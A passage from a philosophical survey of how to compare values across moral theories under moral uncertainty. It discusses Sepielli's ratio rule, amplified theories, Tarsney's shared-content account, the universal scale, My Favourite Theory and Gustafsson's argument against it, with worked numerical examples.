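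A sceptic can still ask what entitles Inti to treat the badness of going without as fixed. Aboodi answers that her intuitions and other evidence may support it, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they never could. This answer seems enough to block the inference from the cycle, which gives no reason to think Inti has made a mistake. The answer doesn't help with theories she did not construct.

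### Amplified theories

The ratio rule also leaves no room for amplified theories, which would be awkward even if it never gave two rates.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that one theory could be an amplified version of another. They imagine a woman who thinks the welfare of her family and friends has extra value because of her relationships with them. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally, and sees two possible reasons why. On *Benthamite utilitarianism*, relationships never add value, so her friends matter only as much as she had thought strangers did. On *kinship utilitarianism*, she stands in a morally valuable relationship to every human being, so strangers matter as much as she had thought her friends did. If she used to value a friend's welfare at 10 and a stranger's at 1, everyone now counts for 1 on the first view and for 10 on the second. The two views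 rank all options and gambles identically, but ten times as much is at stake on the second.

The views also explain the wrongness of killing differently. On the Benthamite view, killing someone is wrong because it reduces welfare. On the kinship view, it also violates a duty that comes from a relationship, so the killer commits two wrongs. The woman might reasonably be disappointed to learn that the Benthamite view was true, or feel a new connection with strangers on learning that the kinship view was. The difference could also affect what she ought to do. Suppose she has credence 0.2 in one of these views and 0.8 in a theory on which keeping a certain promise is better, by 2 of her old units, than breaking it to save three strangers. Weighted by credence, keeping the promise is favored by 1.6 units, while the rescue is favored by 0.6 if her form of utilitarianism is Benthamite and by 6 if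 it is the kinship form.

MacAskill and colleagues aim this argument at structural accounts, which compare theories by features such as the range or spread of their values and ignore which options have those values. They don't count Sepielli's rule as one, though *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* groups it with accounts based on "structural agreements". Applying the argument to the ratio rule is an inference from what they wrote, but a direct one, because the rule uses only ratios and the two forms of utilitarianism have all their ratios in common.

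A defender of the rule could reply that the two views differ only in why people matter, not in how much. The promise example can't refute this, because it assumes the difference in size. The point about fitting feelings is better evidence, but people who share Sepielli's original view might not share the intuition. The conflicting rates are a stronger objection, because they follow from the rule itself and don't depend on whether amplified theories are possible.

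### Attempts to repair the rule

To keep the rule, one might give one background ranking priority over the others. Priority can't depend on the extent of agreement in the case of average and total utilitarianism, because the two theories agree completely within every population. One could instead use the background most similar to the choice, but the exchange rate would then vary from choice to choice. Suppose a person with equal credence in utilitarianism and prioritarianism makes one decision about people at welfare level 16 and another about people at level 64. In the first, at a rate of 9 utilitarian units to 1 prioritarian unit, she accepts a loss of 1.1 prioritarian units for a gain of 12 utilitarian units. In the second, at a rate of 16.5 to 1, she accepts a loss of 14 utilitarian units for a gain of 1 prioritarian unit. Overall she has lost 2 utilitarian units and 0.1 prioritarian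 units, so refusing both exchanges would have been better according to both theories. Tarsney notes that Ted Lockhart's proposal to reset the scale in every choice has the same defect.

A fixed rate avoids this, but if we set it by averaging the conflicting rates, the answer depends on how we take the average. The mean of 9 and 16.5 utilitarian units per prioritarian unit is about 12.8, and at that rate the person should help the newborn. If we instead average the number of prioritarian units per utilitarian unit, 1/9 and 1/16.5, the rate is equivalent to about 11.7, and she should help the older person. The geometric mean is about 12.2 whichever way we express the rates, but we would still have to decide which backgrounds to include and how to weight them. For average and total utilitarianism, the rates run through 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. In the three-theory table, any average that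 treats the theories alike makes all three units equal, which removes the contradiction only by rejecting every rate that the rule supplied.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend something like averaging. They think there are many prioritarian theories, which share their ratios but differ in how much is at stake, and that a person should divide her credence among them. She should give very little credence to a version on which a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. This is coherent because each rate belongs to a different theory. But a defender of the ratio rule can't take this approach, because the versions are amplifications of one another and the rule assigns them all the same stakes.

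The remaining repair is to restrict the rule. Excluding gambles would remove only the conflicts that depend on gambles. Applying the rule only when two theories yield a single rate would rule out comparing humans-only with all-sentient utilitarianism, the comparison that made the rule attractive. It would also still allow the three-theory cycle, because each pair in the cycle yields a single rate once gambles are excluded. If we required consistency among all the theories in which a person has any credence, a slight credence in a third theory could leave the first two without an exchange rate.

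A more promising restriction would distinguish between the two backgrounds for humans-only and all-sentient utilitarianism. The worlds without animals seem to be the right place to set the rate, because they differ only in human welfare, whose value the two theories explain in the same way. In the other background, the number of animals rises with the number of humans, and the ratios match although the theories disagree about the value of half of what is there. But the ratios match equally well in both backgrounds, so anyone who restricts the rule in this way is relying on the shared explanation rather than the ratios to set the rate.

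## What has been proposed in place of the ratio rule

A replacement for the ratio rule has to use something besides ratios. Sepielli suggested two replacements in the dissertation where he gave up the rule.

### Blame and paradigm acts

One suggestion was to measure value differences by blame. MacAskill and colleagues find the exact proposal unclear, but they take the main idea to be that equally strong blame corresponds to equal differences in value. For example, if a person would blame someone as strongly for lying, if T1 were true, as for breaking a promise, if T2 were true, then lying is as much worse than telling the truth on T1 as breaking the promise is worse than keeping it on T2. Blame allows this comparison because it is the same attitude whichever theory she supposes to be true.

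But people differ in how readily they blame. A mild person might blame hardly anyone even if a very demanding theory were true, and someone else might be too depressed by a theory's truth to blame anybody. Neither makes the stakes on those theories any smaller. Asking how strongly a person *ought* to be disposed to blame doesn't help, because utilitarians judge such dispositions by their effects, and going easy on a serious wrong might do the most good.

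MacAskill and colleagues think the best version measures a value difference by how much blame would be fitting, whatever the effects of blaming. Gustafsson and Torpman object that an act can be wrong yet blameless. For example, suppose act A is slightly better than act B, and B is slightly better than act C. Doing B instead of A, or C instead of B, may be too small a lapse to deserve any blame, while doing C instead of A deserves a little. If blame measured value differences, two differences of zero would add up to a difference greater than zero.

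Fitting blame also needs its own interval scale. Within a single theory, we can use gambles to compare differences in value. Here, the gambles would have to be over which theory is true. But MacAskill and colleagues, crediting Riedener, note that a moral theory's objective chance of being true can only be 0 or 1. If we use credences instead, the account becomes much like another of Ross's proposals, which derives comparisons from what a person should do when she is unsure. Suppose she has credence 0.1 in a theory that favours A and 0.9 in a theory that favours B, and it is appropriate for her to do A. On Ross's proposal, that fact makes A's lead over B in the first theory at least nine times as large as B's lead over A in the second.

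Deriving exchange rates between moral theories from judgements about what to do under uncertainty seems to reverse the order of explanation. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Kate, who has credence 0.8 in common-sense views about money and 0.2 in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of hers to people in extreme poverty. If we think she should give, that is because we already think much more is at stake if Singer is right. Gustafsson adds that many different sets of such judgements could be consistent. Each set would yield its own exchange rates, and the choice among them seems arbitrary.

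The dissertation's other suggestion was to define a unit by a pair of paradigm acts, such as listening to music and killing for fun, as a metal cylinder near Paris once defined the kilogram. The difference in value between the two acts would be one unit on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories disagree too much for any pair to work. An egoist and a utilitarian will disagree widely about how much worse killing for fun is than listening to music. Even a choice that affects only the chooser, such as whether to drink a cup of tea or go on writing, makes a poor standard. To compare average and total utilitarianism by the value of the tea, we would again have to pick a population size.

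### Comparisons that a person already has in mind

In the 2018 essay *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli accepts the objection to shared rankings, which he credits to Brian Hedden and to a 2008 personal communication from Toby Ord. He thinks Ross did better by appealing to the values behind a ranking. But even if two theories agreed about those values, it wouldn't follow that their differences were equal in size. Sepielli turns instead to what people have in mind when they begin to doubt a moral view.

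His example is a university student who has never thought much about factory farming. She learns how it works and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. Until then she might have thought that buying the meat was harmless, and even slightly good because it raised farm workers' wages a little. This description doesn't determine how value on her old view compares with value on her new one. Cruelty to humans could be a grave wrong on both, or a grave wrong on the old view and a trivial one on the new. But it would be odd for her to conclude that cruelty to humans might not be so bad after all, when her new thought is that factory farming might be very bad.

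Sepielli infers that the student is unsure between particular versions of the two views, and that these versions include the claim that cruelty to humans is equally bad on both. He suggests that we overlook such comparisons because they make no practical difference to someone who is certain of one theory.

That seems right about the student, but someone persuaded by the arbitrary-unit argument will deny that any version of a theory can include such a comparison, because the argument implies that the comparison is meaningless. Sepielli also grants that in many cases comparisons seem impossible or too rough to be useful. A person who learned about Kant and Mill from separate books may have no comparison in mind.

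### Tarsney's appeal to shared content

Tarsney takes the common unit from the things that theories agree are valuable. In his main example, Clara is certain that only consequences matter and that pleasure is good in itself, but she is unsure whether beauty is too. On T1 only pleasure has value, and on T2 beauty has value as well. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and call the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on T2 an aestheton. If Clara's credence in T1 is p, the expected value of an option O is

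EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

Pleasure counts in full because it has value on both theories, while beauty counts only in proportion to Clara's credence in T2. Suppose p, her credence in T1, is 0.6, and she can pay for a funfair that would produce 10 hedons or a garden that would produce 7 hedons and 9 aesthetons. The funfair is better by 3 on T1, and the garden is better by 6 on T2. The garden's expected value is 7 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.6 and the funfair's is 10, so she should choose the garden.

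The ratio rule would also have let Clara take her unit from other agreements between the theories. For example, if three gardens produce 0, 1 and 2 hedons and the same numbers of aesthetons, they are worth 0, 1 and 2 on T1 and 0, 2 and 4 on T2. The ratios match, so the rule would make a hedon worth half as much on T2 as on T1. On Tarsney's account this match is irrelevant, because half of the gardens' value on T2 comes from beauty, and the theories disagree about beauty. His account lets only differences that consist entirely of pleasure set the rate, a restriction that a defender of the ratio rule needed but could not get from ratios alone.

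The account also covers some theories that share no values. Someone may have credence in one theory on which only pleasure has value, a second on which only knowledge does, and a third on which both do. The third theory includes a rate for trading pleasure against knowledge, which she can use to compare the first two. This works as long as all the theories on which both have value agree about the rate.

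When theories share a value but weigh it differently, Tarsney looks at how they explain the weights. Suppose Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of well-being. If the reason for the double weight is that deprivation is bad beyond the suffering it causes, then the badly off matter more than they do on utilitarianism and the well off matter the same. If the reason is that people above the threshold can no longer demand that others value their well-being equally, then the well off matter less. If the double weight has no explanation, Tarsney thinks we can still say that the interests of the badly off are worth between one and two times what they are worth on utilitarianism.

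Even such a rough rate settles many choices. Suppose Simone has equal credence in the two theories and can give 12 units of well-being to someone badly off or a larger amount to someone well off. She should help the badly off person if the larger amount is below 16, and the well-off person if it is above 18. Between 16 and 18, the answer depends on which permitted rate she uses.

Theories can also share a way of handling uncertainty. In Tarsney's example, David thinks an absolute prohibition applies whenever an act is more likely than not to violate it. He can save ten people only by killing Thomas, but he is unsure whether Thomas is an innocent threat and whether killing innocent threats is wrong. Tarsney suggests that David must not kill Thomas if his credence that both claims are true exceeds 0.5. If he has independent credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in these claims, his credence in both is 0.48,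 so he may kill Thomas, and he can reach this answer without an exchange rate.

MacAskill and colleagues charge Tarsney with begging the question. His account escapes contradiction in the cycle of pleasure, knowledge and beauty because he presumes only that a hedon is worth the same on every theory *other things being equal*. On his account, a person who thinks the goods trade off differently on different theories is irrational unless she has some belief that explains why one of them is worth more on one theory than on another. But sceptics about comparison deny that anyone needs beliefs of this kind. MacAskill and colleagues also want an account to explain why comparisons are true, and the fact that people have beliefs about them, or ought to, does not explain this.

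The charge is partly fair. Tarsney openly presupposes that a hedon has the same value on T1 and T2, and he stipulates that Clara has no doubts about how much value that is. Anyone who accepts the arbitrary-unit argument will reject the stipulation, because it assumes that "the same amount of value on both theories" is meaningful. The theories' shared account of why pleasure is good doesn't answer this objection, since, as Sepielli says against Ross, theories can agree about the source of a value without being comparable.

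But Tarsney's aim is narrower than the charge suggests. He wants to show that people can hedge in some cases, which requires only a condition that is sometimes met. MacAskill and colleagues also rely on the same judgement when they treat a human life as equally valuable on humans-only and all-sentient utilitarianism. They and Tarsney largely agree about which comparisons hold but disagree about what makes them true.

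### A scale that exists before any theory

MacAskill and colleagues answer that question by treating choiceworthiness as a property that comes in amounts, and by holding that these amounts exist whichever moral theory is true. They model the view on a dispute about mass. *Comparativists* think facts about mass are fundamentally about relations, such as one object's being heavier than another. *Absolutists* think each object has its own amount of mass, and that these amounts explain the relations. Only an absolutist can make sense of a world just like ours except that everything has twice the mass, because the mass relations would be the same in both worlds.

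If each option has its own amount of choiceworthiness, two theories can have the same ratios between differences even though every difference is twice as large on one of them. The difference between options A and B is the same on theories T1 and T2 if their amounts would be equally far apart whichever theory were true. This *universal scale* proposal denies the arbitrary-unit argument's premise that choiceworthiness is only a ranking of gambles.

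MacAskill and colleagues argue that their view also makes sense of ordinary remarks such as "this is better than I thought it was." The main reason for doubting absolutism about mass is a reluctance to believe in abstract properties, and they think this should trouble moral realists less, who already believe in moral facts. But they concede that a person should perhaps have some credence in comparativism about choiceworthiness, and that any theories she gives credence to on the assumption that comparativism is true may be incomparable with the rest.

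The universal scale doesn't settle where any theory lies on it. Asking for the exchange rate between utilitarianism and a theory of rights means asking how to divide one's credence among infinitely many amplified versions of each. MacAskill and colleagues would approach this like any other moral question, using intuitions about cases and more theoretical arguments while changing existing beliefs as little as possible. They apply this to the woman who came to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. In their view, she should put most of her credence in the Benthamite version if the new view's simplicity persuaded her, and in the kinship version if she was struck by how arbitrary it is that she is close to some people and not to others.

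Gustafsson grants the universal scale for the sake of argument but objects that it only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. The standard arguments for utilitarianism don't support any version over an amplified one, and he finds it hard to see how any argument could. The woman's case suggests that some arguments can, because her reasons for changing her mind bear on how much is at stake, but only relative to what she believed before. Someone who meets utilitarianism and a theory of absolute rights as complete theories has no earlier view to hold fixed when comparing them.

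How she divides her credence matters a great deal, because each version counts in proportion to its credence multiplied by its size. Suppose she gives half of her credence in utilitarianism to the version that seems natural to her, a quarter to a version ten times as large, an eighth to a version a hundred times as large, and so on. The products (0.5, 2.5, 12.5, ...) keep growing, so their sum is infinite and utilitarianism would outweigh any rival with finite stakes. She can avoid this only if her credence falls faster than the stakes rise.

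### Carr's single value function

Jennifer Rose Carr, in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), proposes leaving theories out of the calculation. As Aboodi explains it, a person divides her credence among hypotheses about a single function, whichever one assigns the options their true moral values. Like Sepielli's original method, Carr's starts from beliefs about the options at hand. If all the hypotheses use the same unit, the person can calculate expected value without comparing theories.

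Aboodi agrees, but asks how a person could be justified in holding such a set of credences. Thinking about functions instead of theories doesn't help the man torn between W. D. Ross and Singer, because he still has no reason to believe that the two philosophers' functions use the same unit.

Aboodi thinks that how we can compare hypotheses depends on the source of the uncertainty. If it comes from trusting experts or disagreeing with peers, the hypotheses have no common unit, and it is hard to see how anyone could find the right rate for converting between them. But a person whose own intuitions conflict can build the hypotheses herself in a single unit, as Inti did when deciding whether to eat the fish.

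It would make no difference if Inti thought of her two hypotheses as theories. Aboodi therefore suspects that Carr's proposal may work only where explicit comparisons between theories would also be justified. He also thinks Tarsney could avoid an objection from Carr by making the significance of shared content depend on a person's evidence.

### Whether we can do without comparisons

*My Favourite Theory* is the rule of following whichever theory one has most credence in. It doesn't need exchange rates, so it avoids the difficulty of finding them. Gustafsson and Torpman defended it in 2014.

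*Variance normalisation* keeps the expected-value sum but sets the rate by rescaling each theory's numbers until their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the same on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues recommend it for theories that can't be compared, but reject it as an account of how comparable theories compare. The earlier example had an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and the same world with 800 animals added. These are worth 0, 100 and 100 on humans-only utilitarianism and 0, 100 and 500 on all-sentient utilitarianism. Equalising the variance divides the all-sentient numbers by about 4.6, so a human life would be worth only about 22 per cent as much if animals count as if they don't.

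The formula also gives a rate for comparing two theories when a person may reasonably think there is none. MacAskill and colleagues describe Beth, who is certain that pleasure and accomplishment could not be weighed against each other even if both had value. It seems natural for her to think that a theory on which only pleasure has value cannot be compared with one on which only accomplishment does.

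Gustafsson turned against My Favourite Theory in 2022, with an argument that also applies to variance normalisation. Suppose a person has credence 1/2 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She is about to hear of a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 1/2 + ε and lower her credence in the other to 1/2 − ε, where ε is more than 0 and less than 1/4. She thinks it equally likely that the argument will favour either theory. She will then choose between going up and going down, with these values:

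| Theory the argument favours | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

If she follows My Favourite Theory, she will go up whichever theory the argument favours, because going up is better on the theory that she will then find more credible. To see how good this plan is on T1, we need the probability that the argument will favour T1 if T1 is true. Her credence that T1 is true and the argument favours it is (1/2 + ε) × 1/2. Dividing by her initial credence of 1/2 in T1 gives 1/2 + ε. The plan's expected value on T1 is therefore

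(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε.

Always going down is worth 4, while always going up is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 because ε is below 1/4. If ε is 0.1, for example, always going up is worth 3.4. The calculation for T2 is the same, so My Favourite Theory leads her to a plan that is worse on both theories than an available alternative. The argument uses no exchange rate, because each calculation uses only one theory.

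Variance normalisation leads to the same choices. With only two options, it makes the difference in value between them the same on both theories, so one should always follow the more credible theory. One could instead measure the variance over all possible options, but on total utilitarianism their values have no upper or lower limit, and the variance may be undefined. MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by weighting possible options by a probability distribution. Gustafsson objects to their suggestion that the weights be a person's fundamental prior credences, because what she should do now would then depend on what she believed in the past. She could also choose a plan at the start and stick to it, but she would then have to ignore the new argument when it came.

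The stakes in this case depend on which theory the argument favours, which may seem odd. Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a separate chance event determines the choice she faces. The same rules then lead her to a plan worth 5 + 3ε on each theory when another is worth 6, which is more because ε is below 1/3. His argument also applies to Tarsney's suggested fallback, in which a person hedges within each group of comparable theories and then follows the most credible group. If T1 and T2 belong to different groups, she will again go up both times.

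A person who maximises expected value at a fixed exchange rate will avoid the bad plan. Let one T2 unit be worth r T1 units, and let ε be 0.1. If the argument favours T1, going up is better only if 0.6 × 1 is greater than 0.4 × 3r, so r must be below 0.5. If the argument favours T2, going up is better only if 0.6 × r is greater than 0.4 × 3, so r must be above 2. No rate meets both conditions. Even someone who chose her exchange rate at random would avoid the bad plan, provided she kept to it. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected value might be the best approach to moral uncertainty even if the exchange rates are arbitrary, though he leaves open that it may be irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory.
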